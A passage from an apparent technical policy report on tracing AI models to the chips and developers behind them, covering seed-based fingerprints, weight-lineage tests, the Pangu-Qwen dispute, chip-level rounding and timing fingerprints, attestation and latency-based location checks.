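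Unemployment Labs estimates that the best chance match in the whole search would score about 8 sigma. A standard approximation for the highest of N chance scores, √(2 ln N), gives 7.7. All six models far exceed this, with best scores between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and no single test in the report scores below 20. Under the scoring formula given earlier, even a perfect match across n values scores only √n, so a score of 1,385 requires at least 1.9 million values. If the rows of V4-Flash hold 4,096 numbers each, the 469 selected rows contain 1.92 million, so the highest score probably belongs to that model.

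These scores assume that the values are independent. If only one in 20 were, a score of 49 would fall to 11, still well above 8. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue also kept some weights out of the search and tested the recovered settings on them afterwards. A seed that had won by luck would have had no advantage on those weights. An accidental match is therefore very unlikely for any of the six models. A programming error, or other hardware with the same layout, could still produce a false result, and the scores do not measure that risk.

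Checking the method against known cases gives a rough estimate of its error rate. Unemployment Labs applied it to 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and the results agreed with all 24 statements. One of the models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which shows 152 blocks and whose technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. If the method were wrong about a share p of all models, it would get all 24 right with probability (1 − p)²⁴. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is 11.7 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence the true error rate could be as high as about 12 per cent.

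The limit is looser for each kind of error on its own. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 24 models had come from Hopper chips and 4 from Blackwells, then by the same calculation the method could falsely flag up to 14 per cent of Hopper models and miss up to 53 per cent of Blackwell models. The mechanism is a better reason for confidence than the count of 24. A Hopper chip has only 132 blocks to divide the work among, so unmodified PyTorch running on it cannot produce a layout for 148. The 24 developers had also disclosed their hardware and had little reason to disguise it, so the test does not measure how often the method would fail against a developer that wanted to mislead.

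### Who has checked the result

DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the findings, but he does not name them. Both companies compete with the developers in question and have accused Chinese firms of copying their models, so a sceptic in Beijing would give their word little weight. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found that the project's public code repository had data for five sets of weights but not for V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. By then, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers reviewers the scripts, selected rows and test outputs on request. Both accounts can be true if only part of the material was public.

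Outsiders do not have to trust either party, because checking a match takes far less computation than finding one. Anyone who knows the seed and the layout has to compute one candidate instead of six trillion. Philox follows a published formula, so a Chinese or an American university could just as easily generate the predicted rows on an ordinary computer and compare them with the file that DeepSeek published. Rounding may change the last digits, so a bit-for-bit test requires time on a B300.

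In mid-November, The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* noted that none of the companies had commented in the sources it reviewed. A developer could dispute the finding by showing that the same seed and the same ordinary code produce the surviving rows on hardware it was allowed to use.

### Other hardware that could leave the same trace, or none

DePue looked for such hardware himself and found one candidate, AMD's MI300X, which competes with Nvidia's chips. It normally has 304 compute units, the counterpart of Nvidia's blocks, but an operator can switch some off. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue ran an MI300X with 148 and then 152 units active, and that the chip reproduced both Blackwell layouts.

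For V4-Flash he could exclude this explanation. Nvidia and AMD chips do arithmetic slightly differently, and they gave different results for 377 of the surviving values. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly. If an AMD chip had created the weights, most of the 377 should have matched AMD's result.

He could not make this distinction for the other five models. If they came from AMD hardware, the developer must have switched off about half of every chip used to create the starting weights, always leaving exactly 148 or 152 units. Nobody has suggested why a developer would give up that much computing power. The United States also restricts exports of this AMD hardware to China, so the AMD explanation would mainly change the suspected supplier, and the suspicion of access to restricted chips would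 largely remain.

A developer can also create the starting weights on an ordinary processor (CPU). PyTorch then uses a different generator, which produces its numbers in one fixed order regardless of how many blocks any accelerator has. A searcher can learn nothing from such a model about the chips that later trained it, and models built with other software may not show the pattern either. For example, Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on special-purpose AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia trace in it. This is consistent with Meituan's statement, but a model started on an ordinary processor and then trained on Nvidia chips would also show no trace.

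### From the first minutes to the following months

Filling a model with random numbers takes minutes at most, while training it takes weeks or months. A developer can create the starting weights on one machine and copy them to a different cluster for training. Unemployment Labs therefore writes that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the conclusion that the developer also trained the model on Blackwells.

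The conclusion is reasonable for a developer that was not trying to hide anything, because a training program normally creates the weights on the chips that will train them, just before the first step, and moving them from elsewhere takes extra work. The 24 models whose developers disclosed their hardware also offer some support, since the chips that created the starting weights were always of the type the developer named.

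DeepSeek's case is harder to judge because the company uses both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The trace is compatible with Huawei's statement that V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, since DeepSeek could have started training on Blackwells and then switched to Huawei chips. But the trace contradicts any claim that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash entirely on Huawei chips.

Models also inherit the trace from the models they are built on. The version of V4-Pro that Huawei's group says it trained further may be an example. If the group's data still lacked the reserved tokens, the rows for those tokens probably kept their Blackwell pattern. Someone who tested only the resulting model might then wrongly accuse the group of using Blackwell chips.

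Separate evidence about Kimi K3's training comes from unnamed people. Tom's Hardware relays a report by The Information that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across data centres. This report agrees with the trace on the chip's generation but perhaps not on the exact chip. Nvidia's usual eight-chip Blackwell servers contain B200s or B300s, which have 148 blocks, whereas K3 shows 152. The accusation by White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who spoke of GB300 chips, fits the trace better. Both accounts could still be true if Moonshot started the model on one kind of machine and trained it on another.

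The trace does not show how many chips took part either, because a thousand identical chips divide the work in the same way as one. DePue instead estimated the numbers from the size of each model. He calculated the total number of operations with the rule of thumb given earlier, then divided it by the number one chip can do in the assumed time at 35 per cent of its rated speed. V4-Pro's total of about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 2,100 chips rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second 60 days, or 1,400 chips 90 days. DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, within a range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, but this checks the method against only one model.

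Press accounts give different chip counts from the table that Unemployment Labs published. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 3,000 chips for V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 12,000 for five runs together. The table gives 2,000 to 3,000 for K3, and its best estimates for the five runs total 6,600 to 9,250. The reported costs differ in the same way. At the report's price of $70,000 per chip, 3,000 to 4,500 chips cost $210 million to $315 million, which explains the $200 million to $300 million per cluster in Financial Express. The table's lower counts give $150 million to $200 million for the largest clusters. The Vanguard says the group revised its report on 12 November, so the journalists may have worked from different versions. It adds that the group is not confident in the chip counts, and a verifier should not treat them as findings about the weights.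 All the counts assume that the chips that started a model also trained it.

### Place and law

The same B300 would have produced the same rows of V4-Flash in Inner Mongolia, Malaysia or Texas, so the trace supports only the part of the February accusation that concerns the type of chip. Other evidence shows that some Blackwells are in China. For example, The Vanguard mentions B300 chips visible on China Telecom's network, but this doesn't connect them to any of the six models.

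Whether a developer broke the law depends on where the chips were and how it got access to them. Unemployment Labs knows of no licence for exporting these chips to China, so a cluster there would point to a violation, though possibly by a supplier rather than the developer. Under US Commerce Department guidance of 31 May 2026, licence requirements can also cover exports to other countries if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as Kasanmascheff notes. A Chinese company's subsidiary that bought Blackwells for a site in Malaysia could therefore need a licence, but the same company could apparently rent time on a foreign owner's chips there without one.

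Renting chips abroad could plausibly explain some of the traces. Fernholz cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, and describes offshore data centres as a popular way for Chinese firms to get computing power. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET told Fernholz's publication that he saw no sense in keeping chips out of China while letting Chinese companies use them freely in Malaysia. If Congress or the Commerce Department banned such rentals, a trace in the weights would be stronger evidence of a violation because there would be fewer innocent explanations for it. At present, an investigator who finds a trace also needs purchase records, rental contracts or a site inspection to establish a violation.

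### When the trace is missing

Kasanmascheff reports that DePue found no such signature in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This does not show that DeepSeek had stopped using Blackwells, because the developer decides how to create the starting weights and which files to publish, and many ordinary choices leave no detectable signature. The method cannot be used if a developer keeps its weights secret.

A developer may also avoid the trace on purpose. The US government expected DeepSeek to do so in February, yet V4-Flash still carried the trace. Perhaps nobody at DeepSeek knew about it, but since 12 November every developer has been able to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of models started on Blackwells used to show the trace, and that models started on other chips never do. A missing trace would then have been five times as likely for a model started on other chips as for one started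 on Blackwells. If developers become careful and the share falls to 20 per cent, the ratio drops to 1.25, and a missing trace has almost no value as evidence.

A Hopper pattern in a future model would also be weak evidence of innocence. Starting weights are ordinary numbers, and a developer under suspicion could make them look harmless at little cost compared with a training run. That puts c_F close to c_H, so the test no longer separates honest developers from dishonest ones. A Blackwell pattern in a Chinese developer's own release is much harder to explain away, because the developer would gain nothing by planting evidence against itself.

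## Tests of whether a model descends from another developer's run

A model's starting weights may have been trained on chips belonging to a different company from the one that released the model. A developer can download another company's open weights and fine-tune them, which means training them further on its own data. It can also prune a model by removing layers or units, or merge two models by averaging their weights. If it then claims the result as its own work, the claim is false, or at best incomplete. Comparing hash codes won't expose the copy, because changing a single weight changes the code.

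Comparing models' answers is unreliable too. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford measured how far various models' next-token predictions diverge. Meta made CodeLlama by training its Llama 2 model further on program code, while another group trained Amber, a model of the same design, from scratch. Yet Amber's predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were. The researchers therefore compare the models' weights instead.

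### An exact test for independent starts

The null hypothesis is that the two models had independent random starts. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Independence here does not depend on training data or settings, so two models trained on the same text from separate random starts count as independent.

The test relies on the fact that swapping two hidden units in a layer of a language model, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. The random number generator draws every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, and ordinary training applies the same rule to each unit, so training was just as likely to produce the same model with its units in any other order. An unrelated model is therefore no more likely to resemble the actual order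 than a shuffled one.

Suppose model A has three hidden units, each with one incoming weight, and the weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1. The suspect model's weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying the two models' weights at each position and adding the products gives a measure of similarity. The table shows this sum for all six orders of A's units.

| Order of A's weights | Similarity to the suspect |
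|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 (actual) | 0.94 |
| 0.9, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.59 |
| 0.1, −0.4, 0.9 | 0.46 |
| −0.4, 0.1, 0.9 | −0.19 |
| 0.1, 0.9, −0.4 | −0.45 |
| −0.4, 0.9, 0.1 | −0.75 |

The actual order scores highest. If the suspect model were unrelated, this would happen one time in six, so p is 1/6, which is weak evidence. But ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, and each such layer in the smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 units.

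Nobody can try all those orders. With T random shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), and Zhu and colleagues reached 0.01 with 99 shuffles. For stronger evidence they pair each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then check whether the paired units have the same positions:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and π(i) is the position of the unit paired with unit i. If every unit pairs with its counterpart in the same position, r is 1. For unrelated models, r varies around zero. With 11,008 units its standard deviation is about 0.0095, so an r of 0.1 is more than 10 standard deviations from zero. The researchers turn each layer's r into a p-value and combine the layers.

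The p-values are exact, so an unrelated suspect model scores below 0.01 one time in a hundred, whatever data either developer used. The proof makes assumptions about the training of only one of the two models, so a developer that knows how it trained its own model can rely on a low p-value without trusting the suspect's developer. But the proof does require random initial weights. If two developers both used the seed 42 and the same code, model shape and type of chip, their models would start with identical weights, and the test would probably link them although neither developer had copied the other.

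Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 public models with the architecture of the smallest Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related according to public documentation. For all 69, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the computer's standard format could hold. One of the related models, Llemma, had 750 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2. At a threshold of 0.01, the test would wrongly flag one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs as related by chance, but a verifier could set the threshold at one in a billion and still catch every related pair in this set. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Meta's Llama 2-70B.

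### Copies that someone has rearranged

A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The shuffle takes almost no computing and leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a dishonest developer can pass almost as easily as an honest one. A high p-value is therefore poor evidence of independence if the developer had a reason to hide something.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a copier who reorders the units has to move both sets together or the model stops working. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once using the signals from each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If one model descends from the other, the pairings agree however the copier has shuffled the units. The test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results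 for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and it detected all 69 related pairs.

The researchers imitated a more determined copier by taking Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replacing its 32 hidden-unit layers one at a time with new layers twice as wide, trained from scratch to give the same outputs. The test still detected the descent each time. It can also compare single layers, which helps with pruned and spliced models. Meta had disclosed that it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B, and the test identified which layers Meta had probably kept. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data with different random starts and data orders. None of the four pairs of checkpoints they compared scored below 0.027.

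Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, look for a quantity that shuffling cannot change. They multiply a layer's outgoing weight matrix by its incoming one. If P is the shuffle, the copier turns the matrices into W_out Pᵀ and P W_in, and P cancels in the product:

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

Training gives all models of this kind a similar pattern along the diagonal of the product, so the method subtracts the average of the diagonal and compares what is left. The score is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Compared with Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and CodeLlama 0.336, while none of seven independently trained models exceeded 0.0004. The formal guarantee is weaker than these scores suggest. The method calls a suspect related if it scores higher than every unrelated model in a comparison set, and with seven such models it can only show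 that the p-value is at most 1/8.

In a small test network, a copier who altered the weights to push the score reliably below the threshold lost 12 per cent of the model's performance. Such a loss would make this a costly test, but a copier may be able to evade it with less loss. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the coordinates in which a model's layers exchange information would destroy their score. They argue that common models resist this because these models multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. But in models such as Llama, a copier could first absorb those factors into the next weight matrix, which doesn't change the output, and then rotate freely. Zhu and colleagues' second test should still work after this, because it compares the units' signals, which a rotation doesn't change.

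### Biases that begin with the seed

The tests described so far compare two trained models. *SeedPrints*, by Tong and colleagues, can also link a trained model to its own randomly initialized weights. Even before training, a model given random input rates some outputs higher than others, and the seed determines which. The test feeds both models the same random sequences and finds the outputs that each model rates lowest on average. For each output on both lists, it checks whether the two models' scores for that output rank the sequences in a similar order. If these rank correlations are significantly higher than those between random numbers (p < 0.01), the test classifies the models as sharing a lineage.

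The researchers trained small models in the style of Llama and of Alibaba's Qwen from four seeds, on about 10 billion tokens. Every trained model matched the untrained model it started from, and none matched a starting model from another seed, even with the same data in the same order. The signal is faint, though. In one Llama-style model, the average correlation with the starting model settled at about 0.006. The weakest true match had a p-value of 0.0073 and the lowest p-value for a wrong pairing was 0.026, so the threshold of 0.01 separates them by a narrow margin. The four older methods the researchers tried could not link any of the Llama-style models to its starting model. The version of *SeedPrints* presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 reports that the method also remained effective over large-scale pretraining.

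On a benchmark of 58 public models, *SeedPrints* had an overall AUC of 0.992, the probability that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Two older methods did slightly better, at 0.994 and 0.995. The weakest result for *SeedPrints* was 0.929, for descendants of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B. Long further training also weakens the signal. The p-value against Llama 2 was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna, after 370 million extra tokens, but 0.002 for CodeLlama, after 500 billion. Zhu and colleagues' test gave CodeLlama a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so a verifier who holds both sets of trained weights has little reason to prefer *SeedPrints*.

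### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later an account named HonestAGI claimed in an analysis on GitHub that the model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost, the correlation was 0.927, and Huawei's code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

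Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The accusation also put this claim in doubt, because a model that started from Qwen's weights would have been partly trained on whatever chips Alibaba had used. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright line, which is evidence of borrowed code but provides little evidence of where the weights came from.

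The correlation is harder to assess. HonestAGI's method takes the weights that control which earlier tokens a model draws on, measures their spread in each layer, and compares how the spread varies from layer to layer in the two models. In four *SeedPrints* tests on small models with different seeds, this method gave scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.45, so three unrelated pairs scored about as high as Pangu and Qwen, which scored 0.927. It also gave only 0.49 to a true descendant that had been trained further on code. But on the benchmark of 58 public models, this was the method with an AUC of 0.995. The unrelated small models shared an architecture and most of their training data, which may have made them unusually alike. The Pangu score justifies suspicion, but it does not establish that Pangu descends from Qwen.

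HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. zhangxinyue described the author as unnamed, while *SeedPrints* cites a paper with the same title by six named authors. The evidence reported in July did not settle whether Huawei had started from Qwen's weights. A third party could have checked with Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer test, which works on models of different sizes. A clear match would have refuted Huawei's denial, but finding no match would have supported it more weakly, since a skilled copier may know of a disguise that nobody has tested.

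### A secret seed as proof of authorship

None of these tests shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Release dates usually settle this, but they don't help if someone steals a model before its release. An accuser could also fine-tune a rival's model in secret and present the result as an older original. A developer that wants to prove authorship therefore needs evidence that it knew something about the model that no outsider could have known.

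The initialisation seed could provide evidence of who trained a model. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that developers commit in advance to their random training seed, as part of a method for proving what data went into a model. Using the seed to prove authorship is an inference from their idea, not an established practice. The developer would publish a commitment to the seed and to the code that turns it into starting weights. In a dispute, the developer would reveal both, and the verifier would generate the starting weights and look for traces of them in the disputed model.

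A short seed would prove little, because an outsider could recover it from the published weights, as DePue did, and then claim to have known it all along. An early date on the commitment doesn't fully solve this. The outsider could use a single code to commit to a file listing every 32-bit seed, then later reveal whichever one fits. Reusing a seed is worse, since anyone who had recovered DeepSeek-V3's seed could have committed to it long before DeepSeek reused it for V4-Flash.

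PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, which allows about three million times as many seeds as DePue tried. A government might still be able to search them all. A seed of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody could find it by search. The developer would also need a cryptographic generator, since PyTorch's usual ones were not designed to stop people from working backwards from the output to the seed.

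A copier could still plant a trace of a seed of its own. It could overwrite the rows for unused tokens, which do not affect the model's answers, or add a faint copy of its own starting weights to the whole model. Adding one part in a thousand would hardly change the answers, but over a billion weights it would produce a correlation of about 32 sigma. The verifier should therefore test both developers' seeds on both models. Suppose developer B copied developer A's model:

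| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's secret seed | Trace | Inherited trace |
| B's secret seed | No trace | Trace, if B planted one |

B can add its own trace to the copy but not to the original that A holds, so only A's seed appears in both. This test works only if A kept its seed secret and enough of the starting values survive training, which they may not after many trillions of tokens. Even then, the test identifies only who created the starting weights, and a partner or customer may have run the rest of the training.

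### Learning from another model's answers

Tests based on weights do not detect distillation, because the student model learns only from its teacher's answers. Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent of its teacher if it was trained from its own random initialization. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, such students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models.

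*SeedPrints* counts distilled models among the descendants it detects, but those models started from the weights of the model they are compared with. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. A weight test links the result to Qwen but doesn't show that it was trained on R1's answers. The American companies' complaints about distillation therefore need other evidence.

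Some tests use only a model's answers, so they can also be used on models whose weights are secret. *RAFP* (2025) searches for strings of improbable tokens that reliably draw the same response from a model and its descendants. Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles ordinary language, so it tends to leave these responses intact. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models' answers change when the tester makes the same small alterations to a set of questions. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the starting weights or the order of the data gives models distinguishable writing habits, so such tests have differences to detect.

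A student model may pick up some of its teacher's habits, and a verifier who sees only the student's answers cannot easily tell whether those habits came from copied weights or copied text. Lecture slides from the USC INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, list this as an open problem. According to the slides, models with similar data and designs can also behave alike without any copying. Another promising trace mentioned in the slides is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. It can reappear in the output of a student trained on that text, but only if the teacher's developer added it before the copying began.

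## Tying a computation to a kind of chip, a particular chip and a place

Comparing models can show whose weights a developer started from, but not which machines did the computing. The layout trace in DeepSeek's V4 models pointed to a type of chip only because ordinary software happened to leave it there. A verifier who can test the machines directly doesn't have to rely on accidental traces.

### Rounding errors that depend on the chip

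Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, give an example with the numbers 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5, on an imaginary machine that rounds every result to a whole number:

(100.4 + 0.4) + 0.5 → 101 + 0.5 → 102

100.4 + (0.4 + 0.5) → 100.4 + 1 → 101

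Most numbers inside a language model are sums of many products, and a chip adds these products in groups. The circuitry fixes the size of the smallest groups. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the Hopper generation, adds eight products at a time in one common number format. Other generations group them differently, and software determines how the groups are combined. Two properly working chips can therefore give slightly different answers to the same question.

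Zhang and colleagues used these differences to identify the hardware behind an AI service. They asked language models to write random words and recorded the scores that the models gave to possible next tokens. They split each score into the sign, exponent and fraction that a computer stores, and trained a classifier on these parts. In the easier version of the task, the tester has a copy of the model and can run it on every candidate chip. In this version, the classifier always distinguished an A100 from an A6000, a workstation chip. When it had to choose among 18 combinations of chip, number format and software, it was right 83.9 per cent of the time after 256 requests, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. All the mistakes involved the more precise of the two number formats, probably because its rounding errors are smaller.

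Accuracy drops when the tester has no copy of the model, as with a service that keeps its weights secret. Zhang and colleagues report results up to three times better than guessing in this setting. But for language models they tested only whether a classifier trained on some models could recognise the number format, not the chip, used by others. It was right 22.7 to 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even with a copy of the model, the method could not distinguish two chips of very similar design, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. A service that wants to hide its hardware could also add small random errors to the scores.

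A tester can do much better if the operator has to declare its setup. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that a tester can reproduce a language model's output bit for bit if they know the chip model, the exact weights, the software, how the operator divided the model among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handled together). The exceptions were cases where the software adds some numbers in whatever order they arrive. Without such software, random noise can't explain a mismatch, so some part of the operator's declaration must be wrong.

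Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one component of a small Qwen model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. An inspector therefore doesn't need to own the chips it is checking. The operator could publish a commitment to one value from deep inside the model for every record, and the inspector would later recompute some of them at random. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would catch at least one false record with probability

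1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

An operator could use the same kind of program to fake the output of a chip it doesn't have. Cankaya expects imitation to take at least ten times as much computing as the raw arithmetic, which is feasible for a sample but not for a whole service. At that rate, a large server processor would manage about 1.6 × 10¹² useful operations a second, so replacing a single Blackwell at the speed assumed in DePue's estimates would take more than 500 processors. A forger could probably write a faster imitation that runs on its own AI chips. This is therefore a costly test, but nobody has yet measured how much computing a determined forger would need.

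Both studies examined inference, the running of a finished model, so a match identifies the kind of chip that produced the answers. DeepSeek could, for example, train a model on Blackwells and serve its customers from Huawei chips. Cankaya did not test the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates corrections to the weights. Some software for this part adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so anyone who re-runs training may have to tolerate some numerical noise.

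### Telling apart two chips of the same model

Cankaya got identical output from different A100 cards rented from two cloud companies, so rounding errors cannot show whether the chip in a data centre is the one named on an export licence. To check that, a verifier has to measure something that varies from card to card, and the best candidate so far is timing. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips of the same design, and these affect how quickly each part responds.

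In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each block of a rented chip takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. The resulting map hardly changed while an RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell chip, ran at full load for six hours. The fetch times typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average.

Such maps can also reveal the kind of chip. In an H200, 66 blocks are close to one half of the memory system and 66 to the other, and reaching the far half takes 31 extra cycles. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon with 74 working blocks each, and crossing between them takes 30 cycles. The older V100 shows no such division. A cloud company that charged for B200s but supplied H200s would have to fake the B200's pattern.

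The study offers less evidence about individual chips. A classifier matched all 358 blocks from two chips to the correct chip, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 blocks and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so a tester could have told them apart by counting blocks. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this problem and rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model also differ.

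Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, compared 24 rented chips of the same model, the H200. In their test, the blocks of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a seed that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so the owner can't answer a new challenge with an old recording.

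The researchers ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They used eight runs as a reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and 100 per cent of the time when they took the better match from two runs. The lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the two-run result was 98.5 per cent.

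There are only 276 pairs among 24 chips. A registry of 100,000 chips would contain about five billion pairs, and nobody knows how many of those would have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes of temperature. If it doesn't, an honest owner could fail the test after moving a server to a warmer room. An attacker might also learn to simulate a particular chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprint programs and keeping some secret, so that an attacker cannot prepare for all of them.

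### Signatures from inside the hardware

Chip makers offer a more direct way to identify a chip, called attestation, which NVIDIA defines as the cryptographic checking of claims about hardware and software. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, the system computes a hash of its firmware and settings, called a measurement. The verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the measurement.

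The verifier uses the certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine key that the manufacturer hasn't revoked. It also compares the measurement with the manufacturer's list of correct values, which would expose altered firmware. The random number shows that the chip made the signature after receiving the question, so the owner can't reuse an old signature.

Forging the signature without the key is practically impossible, but the verifier has to trust whoever issues the keys. Nvidia issues the keys for its own chips and also supplies the list of correct measurements. Intel offers a separate checking service that customers can run on their own premises, but even then the service gets the correct measurements and the status of the certificates from Nvidia. A manufacturer could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, perhaps because its government ordered it to. An American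 export office can probably accept that risk, but in a treaty between China and the United States, neither side would be likely to rely on keys issued by the other's chip maker.

The key must also stay secret from the chip's owner, who may have the chip in their own building for years. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. An attacker might extract the key with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes, and anyone who has the key can sign for the chip from any computer. Much of the cost of such an attack is probably equipment and expertise, so it could be too expensive for a smuggler with a handful of chips but worthwhile for one with thousands, or for a government.

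A signature of this kind shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. To provide evidence about training, it must also cover the job the machine ran. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype called AICert, which the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, developed with the company Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component on most server motherboards. While the server starts, the TPM records hash codes of the firmware, boot program and important system files. AICert adds hash codes for the training procedure and data, and later for the finished weights, and the TPM certifies the whole record. Anyone who has the weights can compute their hash code and compare it with the certificate.

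The prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with a virtual TPM, which Microsoft provides in software. The verifier therefore has to trust Microsoft, although Aguirre and Millet call this record unforgeable and say that it removes the need for a trusted third party. The prototype covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no outsider had audited it.

Extending the method to a full training run would be difficult. A run on 2,000 chips would use about 250 eight-chip servers, which would exchange results at every step. The records would have to cover these exchanges as well as each server's own work. Otherwise, an unrecorded machine could pass in weights trained on other chips.

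### How far away a chip can be

Timing a signed reply also limits where the chip can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip, which answers with proof of its identity. If the round trip takes time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance d to whatever answered cannot exceed

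d = c · t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives the limit of 1,500 kilometres mentioned earlier. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so Alpay and Alpay use a tighter formula, which gives 1,000 kilometres for the same delay. This tighter limit is less safe against a determined cheat, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

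A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. If the answer takes 50 milliseconds, the chip may be in Inner Mongolia, or it may be nearby on a slow network.

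Accuracy depends on having a landmark nearby. In one of Alpay and Alpay's trials, on a machine said to be in Sofia, the tightest distance limit was 3,168 kilometres and Reykjavik remained possible. For a B200, they used 169 measuring devices from a public network. They discarded one that reported an impossibly short delay, and the others placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres). This would be enough to tell Malaysia from Inner Mongolia, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city.

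The delay measures the distance to whatever holds the key. If a smuggler has extracted the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer in place of a chip running in China. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each question to China, which would noticeably lengthen the delay.

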